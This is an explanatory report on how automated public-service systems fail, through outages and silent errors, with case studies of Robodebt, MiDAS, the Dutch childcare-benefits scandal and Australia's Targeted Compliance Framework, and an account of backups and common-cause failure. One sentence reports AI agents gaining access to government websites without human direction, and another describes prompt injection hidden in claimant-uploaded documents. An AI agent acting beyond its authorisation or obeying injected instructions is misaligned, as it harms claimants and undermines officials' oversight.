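# Stress tests, backups and manual override in automated public services

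## What can go wrong when software runs a public service?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make or largely determine an official decision. The software may use a fixed formula, such as one that calculates a pension from a person's age and contributions, or machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Governments use both to award benefits, assess how much care a disabled person needs and select tax returns for inspection. They also rely on related systems to direct air traffic and answer the public's questions. The practice is older than the current interest in AI and is widespread. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from an inquiry into AI, cites a 2024 report that found the practice in every portfolio of the New South Wales state government.

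A service that depends on software can fail in two ways. In an outage, the system stops or nobody can reach it. In a silent failure, it keeps running and produces wrong or unlawful results. Following one benefit claim through the office shows where each can happen.

### One claim, from application to appeal

Take a woman who has just lost her job. The steps below combine practices from several real services, most of them South Korean.

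South Korea's interior ministry runs a service that uses government records to alert people to benefits they may be able to claim. When someone's employment insurance lapses, the software treats her as unemployed and recommends benefits for job-seekers, according to 서울신문's *몰라서 못 받는 혜택 없게”…AI가 먼저 찾아 신청까지* (2026). It sends her a message to apply if she probably qualifies, or to check her eligibility if it is still uncertain. But the service sends alerts only for benefits that agencies have entered in the ministry's central register, and in September 2026 it covered 64.4 per cent of the 10,965 benefits on offer. If she qualifies for one of the others, she gets no alert and has no way of knowing that she missed one.

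At the evidence stage, a Korean official can look up a claimant's tax or health-insurance record directly, with her consent, so she doesn't have to collect the papers herself. *'정부24' 서류 없는 행정 속도…민원 담당자 1500명 교육*, by the Newspim reporter 김, reports that this service covers 181 kinds of record and is used about 2 billion times a year. A person still reads the record, but the claimant may never see it, so a mistake in her tax file can pass straight into her benefit claim. *보훈심사·치안 현장에 AI 도입…규제·조달·인사·감사까지 6개 분야 확대*, also by 김, reported in September that South Korea's veterans ministry is building a system that checks a claimant's file for missing documents, searches for similar cases and helps to draft the review. An official still makes the final decision.

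According to the Parliament of Australia chapter, software can make the decision, make an interim assessment, recommend an outcome to an official, guide the official through the facts and the law, or automate part of the fact-finding. A person signs the decision letter in most of these cases, but this is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because an official who opens a file and finds a refusal already drafted, with a stack of similar refusals attached, needs time and some confidence to disagree. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong.

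Payment is usually the most mechanical stage. A program calculates each amount using the formula in the legislation and sends all the payments out together, while staff deal with exceptions such as a closed bank account.

If the office refuses the claim, the woman can appeal, and people handle most of that process. The Australian Council of Social Service told the inquiry that she would need reasons she can understand, including an accurate account of how AI contributed, a fair opportunity to challenge the decision, and information about where to get help. An appeal also depends on her suspecting a mistake and on somebody in the office being able to reconstruct how the result came about.

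### Stopping, and running wrongly

People notice an outage because the website shows an error, staff can't open files and the telephones start ringing. When a fire hit a South Korean government data centre in September 2025, hundreds of online services went down and the whole country knew within hours. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has advised Korea to keep strengthening its disaster recovery as the country relies more on digital services.

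A silent failure produces no error message. Suppose a programmer enters the monthly earnings limit for a benefit as 1,200 when the law says 1,250. Everyone who earns between the two figures gets a refusal. The letters look normal, arrive on time and cite the right statute. Each recipient sees only their own refusal, which could plausibly be correct, and nobody sees the pattern unless they look for it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, a fixed-rule system that raised unlawful debts against benefit recipients, ran for years. Deakin Law School told the Australian inquiry that a rights violation which might once have affected a few people becomes systemic when the same algorithm handles every similar applicant.

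A backup protects against the loss of a system but doesn't correct mistakes inside it. If the building that houses the faulty benefit system burns down, a well-run ministry will have a copy elsewhere that takes over within the hour. The copy works as its designers intended, but it applies the same limit of 1,200, so the same people are still refused.

A reviewer who samples refused claims and compares them with the law would catch the wrong limit, perhaps in a week, but couldn't help on the day of the fire because there would be no files to open. A government that has paid for protection against one of these failures can easily believe it is protected against both.

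### The protections in everyday terms

Redundancy means having a second system, supplier, team or check that can do the work of the first. A building with two lifts has redundancy, but if one cable powers both, a fault in that cable stops both. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both a system and its backup, or makes several checks give wrong results at once. Governments mostly buy redundancy as duplicate computer systems. South Korea planned these for its major information systems in January 2026, The Asia Business Daily reported.

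A fallback is a prepared, usually slower way of delivering a service when the normal system is unavailable. For example, a shop whose card terminal fails can take cash and write receipts by hand if someone has already put change and a receipt book in the drawer.

A case override is an official's power to replace the system's result in one person's case. A cashier uses a case override when the till shows a higher price than the shelf and the cashier types in the shelf price. A system stop is the power to suspend an automated system for everyone. The red button at the foot of an escalator gives people this power.

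The power to override a single decision is easy to confuse with the power to stop the whole system. A cashier who corrects one customer's bill helps that customer, but the till goes on overcharging the rest until someone reports it. Stopping the system helps everybody at once, but it deliberately creates an outage. An official who discovers that a benefit system is refusing lawful claims can suspend it, and from then on it also pays nobody. Without a fallback, officials will be strongly tempted to let the faulty system run. A manual route, even a slow one, keeps the service going during fires and power cuts, and it also makes it easier to stop a system that is causing harm without an obvious failure.

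A stress test is a planned trial of whether an institution can keep performing its essential duties during a severe but plausible failure. A school fire drill becomes a stress test when the head teacher blocks the main staircase without warning. The school needs a standard for judging the result, such as getting everyone outside within four minutes. For a public service, that standard is the impact tolerance, which is the longest interruption or greatest harm the institution has decided in advance to tolerate.

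### Rules, scores, assistants and agents

People often say "the algorithm" or "the AI" of systems that have little in common, and the differences affect what can go wrong.

The oldest kind follows fixed rules, which people write as if-then statements and the computer applies. OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* notes that some experts would not call this AI at all. Fixed rules help a citizen with a grievance because the same facts give the same result every time, and anybody with access to the rules can check them against the law. The particular danger of a fixed rule, such as the earnings limit of 1,200, is that the computer repeats any error in it in every case the rule covers.

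A machine-learning program learns from past cases and gives each new one a statistical risk score, such as the likelihood that a claim contains an error. No one wrote a rule that gives a particular claim a score of 83, and in the more complex models even specialists find it difficult to explain a given output. The score also carries over any flaws in the past cases. Alysia Blackman, a legal scholar, reminded the Australian inquiry of an Amazon recruitment tool that learned from mostly male résumés and marked women down for technical jobs.

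Anton van den Hengel, a computer scientist, argued at the inquiry that bias in a machine is easier to measure and correct than bias in a person. Monash University made a similar argument, while the ARC Centre of Excellence on Automated Decision-Making and Society replied that attempts to control bias in outputs had not yet proved effective. Van den Hengel has a point about measurement, since an auditor can run ten thousand test cases through a model but can't give that many to a caseworker. But a claimant who is refused needs to know why in order to appeal, and she can't learn that from a good average across ten thousand cases.

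Chatbots that use language models to generate replies can also be inconsistent. Jie Lu, another computer scientist, told the inquiry that generative AI can give different answers to the same input, so two neighbours in identical circumstances might ask about the same benefit and get different advice. The advice is also sometimes wrong. A chatbot in Seoul's Seocho district, which answers residents' questions and helps them book about 900 public services, reached 97 per cent accuracy in a quality test, according to 송 (2026), in *정확도 97% ‘서초 AI전트’… 900여 개 공공서비스 지원*. At that rate, roughly three answers in every hundred are wrong, and they are presumably worded as confidently as the rest.

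Few ministries train their own language models, so how a public service's assistant behaves can depend on a company's product. If the company updates the model, the assistant's answers may change even though the law and the ministry's instructions have not, and the ministry's tests of the old version are no longer much use. A ministry that knows about this risk can ask for notice of updates and test again.

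Some witnesses wanted to keep language models out altogether. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, proposed prohibiting generative AI in critical infrastructure and government services, and the software firm Castlepoint Systems considered language models too risky wherever a wrong decision could harm an individual. The case for a ban looks strong when a model determines who gets paid and much weaker when a chatbot points people to the right form, but governments have begun to combine these uses.

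An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as databases, email or payment systems. An agent can act on its own wrong judgement by altering a file or submitting a form, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it. Mynavi News' *政府職員18万人がAIエージェントを自作へ、デジタル庁「源内」は何ができる？* (2026) describes this risk in its account of new tools for Japanese officials. The more advanced of these tools can run through tens or hundreds of steps in a row. Agents are also open to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. In a benefits office, any document that a claimant uploads could contain such instructions.

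A standard from Japan's Digital Agency requires users to check AI output and developers to separate permissions and keep audit trails. The requirements for developers may matter more, because a person who approves the last step of a long automated process has probably not checked the earlier ones.

Citizens will also have AI agents. The Korean telecoms company KT is exploring one that helps users submit official applications, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* (2026). Some service providers have already restricted such agents because of worries about accountability, identity checks and personal data. If an agent files a claim with the wrong household income, it is unclear whether the claimant, the company or the ministry should be held responsible.

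### How far governments had gone by late 2026

In 2023, 70 per cent of the countries in the OECD's Digital Government Index had used AI to improve internal processes, and 33 per cent had used it to improve the design and implementation of policy. By 2026, several governments had given the public access to services that use language models. The services that worked mostly answered questions, and most of those that act on a person's behalf were pilots or plans.

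South Korea offers the largest documented example. The OECD counts more than 1,500 services available online through its Government24 portal and other platforms. In March 2026 the interior ministry began piloting AI Government24, which lets people describe what they need in ordinary language, recommends services and explains how to apply. Ministry figures in Asia Today's *말로 하는 민원서류 발급”…‘AI정부24’ 연말 본격 도입* show 28.48 million cumulative users and 30.46 million queries in about three months. Short keyword searches made up 93 per cent of those queries, so most people were using the AI as an ordinary search box.

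By late September the ministry had counted 55.04 million users in six months, 서울신문 reported. South Korea has about 52 million inhabitants, so the figure must include many repeat visits. The ministry also said that 62.4 per cent of the AI's recommendations led to an administrative step and that 85 per cent of 5,897 people surveyed were satisfied. Neither figure measures whether the answers were right, and someone who was politely given wrong advice might well report being satisfied. At Seocho's error rate, 30 million queries would produce about 900,000 wrong answers.

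The ministry planned a December pilot in which people would obtain official documents by talking to the system, with full service in 2027. It also planned for the software to file benefit claims automatically as well as suggest them. It would test this for 19 benefits by the end of 2026 and extend it to 50 the following year.

A narrower service of this sort was already running as a pilot. Since 9 March 2026, Koreans have been able to request certificates and reserve public facilities by chatting in the Naver and KakaoTalk apps (The Asia Business Daily, *Ministry of the Interior and Safety Launches Pilot Service*, 2026). Kakao (2026) said at the launch that the KakaoTalk version runs on the company's own model.

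In late September 2026, the United States opened America.gov, a chatbot that uses official sources to answer questions. The administration intends it to handle Medicare enrolment and passport applications in 2027. It runs at least partly on Google's Gemini models, according to Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*. In the week of the launch, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had gained access to American and Australian government websites without human direction. Britain's official app also has a chatbot, as Government Digital Service's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025) confirms.

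Japan started with its own government staff when the Digital Agency began phasing in agent tools on 20 October 2026. The tools are meant for about 180,000 officials, but Mynavi News cautions that not all of them have agents yet. The government is running trials through fiscal 2026 and will then consider full use from fiscal 2027.

The science ministry had set 15 December for South Korea's most ambitious launch, "AI for all", a free public service that three company-led teams built on Korean models. Its functions include help with tax and government certificates, according to CNA's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says*. On 2 December the companies were still putting their services through a final review, according to The Korea Times' *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). The plan includes agents that connect directly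 to government systems.

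## How did automated systems harm people while seeming to work?

The best-documented harm from automated decisions comes from systems far simpler than the agents South Korea plans to launch. Inquiries, auditors and courts have closely examined four of these systems. Besides Robodebt, they are Michigan's MiDAS, which looked for fraud among the unemployed; a Dutch tax-office model that picked out childcare-benefit claims for checking; and Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises job seekers who miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. All four appeared to work while they were failing, and only the Dutch model used machine learning.

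### Robodebt: a year's income spread over 26 fortnights

Australian benefits depend on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures cover a whole year. Robodebt's designers at the Department of Human Services dealt with this mismatch through income averaging. The software divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight of the year. If this made past benefit payments look too high, the department raised a debt. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, one of Australia's financial regulators, the scheme relied heavily on income averaging to pursue alleged overpayments as far back as 2010–11.

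Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. Her job ends, and from January to June she claims benefit and truthfully reports no earnings. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each one, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. To calculate the resulting debt, assume that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100. These rates are invented to keep the sums easy.

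| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging shows | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on her real earnings | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$150 |
| False debt | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to A$5,850. The error doesn't cancel out over the year, because she claimed no benefit between July and December, when averaging understates her income, so there is no payment to correct in her favour.

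Averaging gives the right answer for someone on the same wage all year, which is perhaps why it looked reasonable to people with salaries, but many benefit recipients have earnings that vary. The expert who examined the method for the royal commission explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. He also found averaging completely inconsistent with the social security policies governments had developed since the 1980s.

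The Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. *Accountability and justice*, which called for a royal commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister's later statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, refers to more than 500,000 victims. The department was meant to exclude some vulnerable people or give them extra help. However, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, by Community Legal Centres Australia, says that staff applied the markers of vulnerability inconsistently and that the markers often lapsed from people's files.

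By the end of 2016, the Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The government that later took office said that victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts had raised concerns, which ministers dismissed or ignored. Tribunal members struck down income averaging in many individual cases. Each ruling worked like an override for a single case, but the department kept using the method. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year. The royal commission revealed that officials had pressed ahead despite knowing the scheme was unlawful, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*.

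The software had no bug in the usual sense. It divided by 26 correctly, and a clerk with a calculator and the same instructions would have produced the same false debts. People chose to treat an average as proof of what someone had earned, and to carry on after tribunals had rejected it. Automation let the department do this hundreds of thousands of times with little or no human oversight. The royal commission concluded that the automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". A clerk who opened the woman's file might have noticed that her job ended in December.

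In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval, bringing total redress to about A$2.4 billion. Of that, A$1.76 billion is debts that the government cancelled or refunded. The rest is compensation, made up of the A$475 million and an earlier A$112 million, or about A$1,300 each for roughly 440,000 people if shared equally. The government had promoted the scheme as a way to recover A$1.7 billion. The inquiry also found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

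Individual accountability has moved more slowly. The royal commissioner referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission under seal. *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion piece in Independent Australia, criticises the commission for hearing all 39 witnesses in its reinvestigation in private. The commission did then publish a 445-page report that named them.

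### MiDAS: a computer that found people guilty of fraud

Michigan went further than Robodebt's debt notices and used an automated system to accuse people of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) applied programmed rules to unemployment claims, and from October 2013 it decided fraud cases by itself. The state later acknowledged that no human had checked the computer's conclusions and that it had made the error worse by automatically imposing large fines and penalties (Bridge Michigan, 2024).

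Fraud involves dishonesty, but a discrepancy between dates or amounts in a database may not show whether the claimant lied, misread a question, or was right and an employer made the mistake. A caseworker can phone and ask, but Michigan's agency skipped that step and treated the computer's finding as the decision.

According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, the agency also used MiDAS for a six-year "look back" at old claims, so some accusations concerned benefits people had received in 2007. Someone accused this way would have to explain a weekly claim made after losing a job during the previous recession.

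Most accounts quote an error rate of 93 per cent. Associated Press (2017) traced this figure to a review, made public in December 2016, that covered only fraud findings made by the computer system alone. The state had confirmed that more than 20,000 (40 per cent) of about 50,000 fraud findings between October 2013 and August 2015 were false, and it expected the number to rise as it reviewed more cases. The two figures are compatible if most of the 20,000 came from a batch of about 21,500 cases that no person had checked.

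Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives a similar figure, 92 per cent, but this is the share of appeals in which the fraud finding was not upheld, according to a state audit in February 2016. Innocent people are presumably more likely to appeal than guilty ones, so this figure probably overstates the error among all findings. But the auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give accused people adequate notice, and that many therefore couldn't appeal in time. The low number of appeals was therefore not evidence that the system was working.

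Financial pressure was part of the background to Michigan's decision to hand these decisions to a computer. Unemployment had peaked at 15.3 per cent, the government had cut spending by US$3 billion between 2009 and 2011, and the unemployment agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion in 2010 (University of Michigan, 2024). An agency in that position has good reason to want to use fewer staff hours per case and recover more money. But these pressures did not force it to drop human review, since the same computer could have sent suspicious claims to a caseworker.

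The agency stopped the automatic findings in August 2015, after 22 months. Claimants sued that year in Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency, and the state fought the case for years. In the summer of 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs were entitled to monetary compensation (Michigan Public, 2022), and that October the state agreed to pay US$20 million. The Michigan Attorney General's announcement, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022), calls the payment fair compensation for people their government had falsely accused.

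The settlement covered only people from whom the state had first taken money on or after a cut-off date, so someone whom MiDAS had wrongly labelled a fraudster could get nothing. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, nearly nine years after the harm. An earlier lawsuit had ended in a settlement that led to reversals and refunds, which were expected to reach more than 35,000 people, according to one estimate at the time.

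### The Dutch scandal: a risk model and a ruinous rule

In the Netherlands, a machine-learning model helped choose whom officials investigated, and separate rules determined what happened to parents who failed the investigation. Accounts of the scandal often treat the model and the rules as one system.

The tax office paid parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the office's risk classification model scored each application by how likely it was to contain an error. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model used a few dozen indicators and was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. One indicator was whether the parent had a second nationality.

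Two parents in Rotterdam could make the same mistake on the same form, but the model might give one of them a higher risk score, partly because she has a Moroccan passport as well as a Dutch one. An official would then open her file and find the mistake, while nobody would open the other parent's file. The official might apply the rules to her exactly as written without knowing that the selection was unfair, and the tax office would record an error in a high-risk case. Training the next version of the model on that result could reinforce the bias.

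The tax office then applied an all-or-nothing reading of the law, which had nothing to do with machine learning. If the Rotterdam mother had received €9,000 in a year and failed to pay €300 of her own share of the fees, a proportionate correction would have cost her a few hundred euros. Under the tax office's reading, she could lose the entire allowance and have to repay €9,000 that she had already given to the childminder. Dutch News reported in *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) that tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud and ordered to repay thousands of euros.

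An unbiased model would have left that rule in place, and the rule would have ruined families at random. If the tax office had only ever reclaimed the amount in dispute, the biased model would still have been discriminatory, but most of the parents it selected would have faced only some paperwork and a modest bill. BTW Media also distinguishes selection from the final decision, and warns against treating the regulator's findings about nationality data as a finding about every individual file.

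Nationality also entered the process outside the model. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines, records that the tax office used dual nationality when assessing applications and looking for organised fraud. At the end of 2016, a childminder agency in Eindhoven noticed that a tax official had an Excel file listing parents' second nationalities, according to NL Times' *Investigation launched into ethnic profiling at Dutch Tax Authority*.

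Complaints from that agency and from a daycare centre in Almere led the Dutch data protection authority to investigate. In July 2020 the authority called the processing of second nationality unlawful and discriminatory. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that the tax office should have removed this information in 2014 but still held it for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018. Most of these people were never accused of fraud. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the tax office told the regulator that it had already dropped the data from the risk model and had deleted it entirely by mid-2020.

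Most parents who went to court in the meantime had found no relief. The Raad van State, the highest Dutch administrative court, upheld the tax office's position. The judges, like the parents, saw the files one at a time. In Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), the data protection authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, complained that the court had apparently never noticed how many of the cases concerned people with two nationalities.

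The cabinet of Mark Rutte resigned over the affair in January 2021. That November the regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million, and the state set up a separate compensation scheme for parents. In 2024 a parliamentary commission under the Socialist MP Michiel van Nispen blamed institutions well beyond the tax office. It found that the government had acted illegally and that MPs and the press had stirred up hype about fraud, and it warned that the same thing could happen again.

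### The Targeted Compliance Framework: "must" becomes "may"

Australia's next failure, in the Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF), began some months before the royal commission on Robodebt. The TCF has operated since July 2018, mostly through an automated system that follows fixed rules. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia, which pays the benefits, imposes the penalties.

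Job seekers collect demerit points when they miss compulsory tasks such as appointments and job applications. If they reach five points and Services Australia then finds them capable of meeting the requirements, they enter the Penalty Zone. There, they lose one week's payment for the first failure without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment for the second. At the third, the payment stops, and they have to go four weeks without it and apply again.

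Until April 2022, the decision-maker "must" by law impose the penalty at that last step if a person had persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse. The software worked the same way. An official at Services Australia considered the person's excuse and, if it wasn't good enough, recorded the failure. The computer then cancelled the payment automatically.

On 8 April 2022 an amendment replaced "must" with "may", so an official who rejected an excuse also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response to that person's failure. The government's explanatory papers gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. That person may have no good excuse, but taking away a month's income would be grossly disproportionate.

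Nobody changed the software after the amendment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how the system still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded the failure. Parliament had in effect given officials a case override, but the software gave them no opportunity to consider the new question, a problem that Australia's aged-care assessment tool would also raise. A person took part in every decision, but the officials were still answering the 2018 version of the question and didn't consider the new one.

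DEWR drafted the law and then overlooked it. The department told the Ombudsman that the amendment was meant to "better reflect existing practice", so staff saw no reason to change anything. The policy team assumed that the legal team understood how the automation worked, the legal team assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording meant, and neither checked. The legal team also said the amendments had never been designed to support automated decisions.

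Services Australia came close to catching the problem. In April 2021, after seeing a draft of the bill, it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and wrote that it was "critically important" to meet. The two agencies met on 27 April, and DEWR repeated afterwards that it expected no changes to policy or process. The Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again before the bill reached Parliament a month later. He accepted that the agencies were working fast on a large bill, but concluded that Services Australia should have pressed harder.

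Quality checks didn't help because they relied on the same assumptions as the system they were checking, which resembles a common-cause failure. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, the written instructions that programmers work from, but could not show the Ombudsman that anyone had tested those rules against the statute. Services Australia had a system for finding decisions that the law didn't support, but its staff also believed the automatic cancellations were lawful, so they had no reason to flag them.

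The software also had ordinary bugs. In April 2020, DEWR's IT staff found the first, which kept people in the Penalty Zone for longer than the rules allowed. That bug and a similar one from the following year affected 1,165 job seekers. Fixing them created a third, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. None of these bugs caused the unlawful cancellations of 2022. At the cancellation step, the program did what its designers had intended in 2018, so better programming alone would not have fixed the problem.

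External lawyers spotted the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024. It made no public announcement. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September, when it knew only of a risk, but thought the draft advice in March gave it enough to act on. He thought that between March and July the department chose to pass the risk to job seekers when it could have carried it itself.

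By then 964 people had unlawfully lost their income support. The computer automatically cancelled another 45 people's payments after the pause, under a different section of the law that applied to people who failed to reconnect with employment services within four weeks. DEWR didn't pause cancellations under that section until 24 September. Anyone planning to stop a system needs to know every way it can cause the harm.

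The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a second report on the same affair, counts 985 unlawful decisions affecting the 964 people, because some lost their payments more than once. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected but only 16 per cent of the people using the employment service. Almost a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

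The number may be much larger. The second report also mentions concerns about the reconnection power and cites an analysis in The Guardian that puts illegal cancellations at more than 300,000. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) claims that the government cancelled more than 80,000 payments in one year under the rules it has since brought back. Those figures come from journalists and campaigners, whereas DEWR and the Ombudsman agree on 964.

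DEWR first wrote to affected people about compensation in June 2025, 11 months after the pause. It decided to compensate only people whose payments would have continued if an official had applied the law properly. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each, or roughly four weeks of benefit. They had to make a separate claim to recover anything more, such as interest on a loan taken out to pay the rent. The Ombudsman judged this approach unfair because people had to find three-year-old records to repair the department's own error.

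The government has since budgeted A$44 million for repairs, much of it for human decision-makers (The Point, *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report*, 2026). DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026) that the power used for the 964 cancellations would stay paused until early 2027, when people would exercise it with real discretion. The power behind the other 45 cancellations came back into use on 26 October 2026, despite objections from welfare groups, who warned of unresolved legal concerns and inadequate safeguards (The Point, *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards*, 2026).

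The 2022 amendments also required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a binding set of rules on matters such as natural justice, bias and privacy in employment services, but this safeguard was still missing at that point. The department delayed the framework so that it would fit the wider reforms after Robodebt. According to DEWR, it consulted the public on a draft in September 2026, more than four years after Parliament had asked for the framework.

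### Who had to prove what, and how long the stop took

In all four cases, the agency could act on a computer's output, and the person affected had to produce the evidence to reverse that action. The time between a warning and the system being stopped is harder to compare, because it depends on what counts as a warning.

| Case | What the person had to show | Earliest dated warning here | Stop | Delay |
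|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Real earnings in each fortnight, sometimes years earlier | Heavy public criticism, end of 2016 | November 2019 | Almost 3 years |
| MiDAS | That they had not committed fraud, often without proper notice | State audits of 2016, after the event | August 2015 | Not measurable |
| Dutch childcare benefits | That they had met every condition for the allowance | Childminder agency sees the nationality list, end of 2016 | Nationality data deleted by mid-2020 | About 3½ years |
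| Targeted Compliance Framework | A reasonable excuse for the missed task | Lawyers identify the error, September 2023 | July 2024 | Almost 10 months |

The Australian job seekers come out best on this measure, but the table makes DEWR look better than it should. The Australian Council of Social Service, or ACOSS (2025), had opposed the framework since 2018 and had warned successive ministers that it was causing serious harm. Counted from 2018, the delay was six years. Ministers could correctly reply that a general objection to a policy doesn't identify which line of the program is unlawful. But the 2023 warning was specific and came from lawyers the department was paying for legal advice, and stopping still took most of a year.

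Placing the burden of proof on the individual can be reasonable. A job seeker knows why she missed an appointment and the department doesn't, so the law requires her to explain. The burden becomes unreasonable when the agency made the error and holds the records that would expose it. People who received Robodebt letters had to find payslips from years before to disprove a figure the department had calculated by division. In the Post Office Horizon case, British sub-postmasters similarly had to contest shortfalls that faulty accounting software had created.

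The burden also distorts the information that reaches the agency. People who have lost their payslips, never received the notice or can't face the paperwork don't appeal, and managers may take their silence as agreement. In Michigan, inadequate notices kept innocent people out of the appeal figures, and in Australia, some Robodebt recipients couldn't answer the letters because of disability or distress. Successful appeals mostly helped only the person who appealed, since a tribunal that cancels one debt doesn't oblige anyone to look for other wrongful debts.

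Agencies also required far more proof to stop their own systems than to cut off someone's payments. At Services Australia, an official could end someone's income the same day with a single entry on a screen. DEWR wanted months of legal advice before it would stop the cancellations, and the final version arrived two months after the pause. The compensation process that DEWR opened in October 2026 partly corrects this imbalance. Staff use the department's data to identify people who probably lost money and invite them to claim, but those people still have to apply.

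## Why do backup systems fail along with the systems they protect?

A second copy of the software would not have helped anyone harmed by Robodebt or MiDAS, because those systems never stopped running. Duplicate equipment protects against outages, and it usually does this well. Bryan Bedford, who heads the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told Congress in December 2026 that the agency's telecommunications network "breaks every day" somewhere in the country, according to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. Passengers often don't notice, because another line or machine takes over. When the backup fails too, it is usually because it shared something with the main system, such as a building, a damaged file or a program.

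### Copied data, standby servers and twin sites

The cheapest form of technical redundancy is a copy of the data. A benefits office might copy its claim records every night to a disk in another city. If the office burns down, the records survive, except for whatever staff entered since the last copy. But automated payments can't resume until technicians find working machines, install the software, load the records and check the result. This can take days, or weeks if the ministry must first buy the machines.

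A standby server is a second machine with the software already installed. If it also has current data, it can take over within minutes, or within hours if staff have to switch over by hand. For South Korea's government computers, Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) distinguishes a standby server, which starts immediately after a failure, from a replicated storage system, which preserves the data but needs more time to restore service.

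The fastest and most expensive arrangement is to run two sites at once, which engineers call active-active. Both handle real claims and exchange data continuously, so if one fails, the other carries on without interruption, as Asia Business Daily's *Disaster Recovery System Hindered by Budget Constraints... Gongju Center Opening Still Delayed* explains. This works only if each site has enough spare capacity to take on the other's load. If both normally run at 60 per cent of their limit and one fails, the other will have to handle 120 per cent of its limit and may fail too.

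Twin sites must also keep identical records. If the cable between them breaks while both are running, both could pay the same claim. Engineers prevent this by making one site stop accepting changes until the link returns, so a broken cable can cause a partial outage even though both sites still work.

The faster a backup takes over, the more closely it has to follow the main system, including its mistakes. If a technician accidentally deletes 10,000 claims at ten in the morning, a twin site deletes them a moment later, while last night's copy still has them. In a fire, the twin site keeps the service going, while last night's copy only saves the records. A ministry that wants protection from both kinds of failure needs a twin site and an older copy that the running system can't alter.

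### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Suppose a benefit system fails on 1 day in 100, and so does its backup. If the failures are independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in the other more likely, the chance that both fail on the same day is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. That is about one day in 27 years.

Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures come from something they share, such as a power supply. Each system still fails on 1 per cent of days, 0.1 per cent from the shared fault and 0.9 per cent from faults of its own. Both are down if the shared fault occurs, which has a probability of 0.001, or if each has its own fault on the same day, which has a probability of 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, so both systems fail together about once in 925 days, or every two and a half years, rather than once in 27 years as they would if their failures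 were independent.

Engineers call this the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of failures that have a common cause, here 0.1. If q is each system's chance of failing, the chance that both fail is approximately βq + ((1 − β)q)². Karl Fleming introduced the model for safety equipment in nuclear plants in *A Reliability Model for Common Mode Failures in Redundant Safety Systems* (1975).

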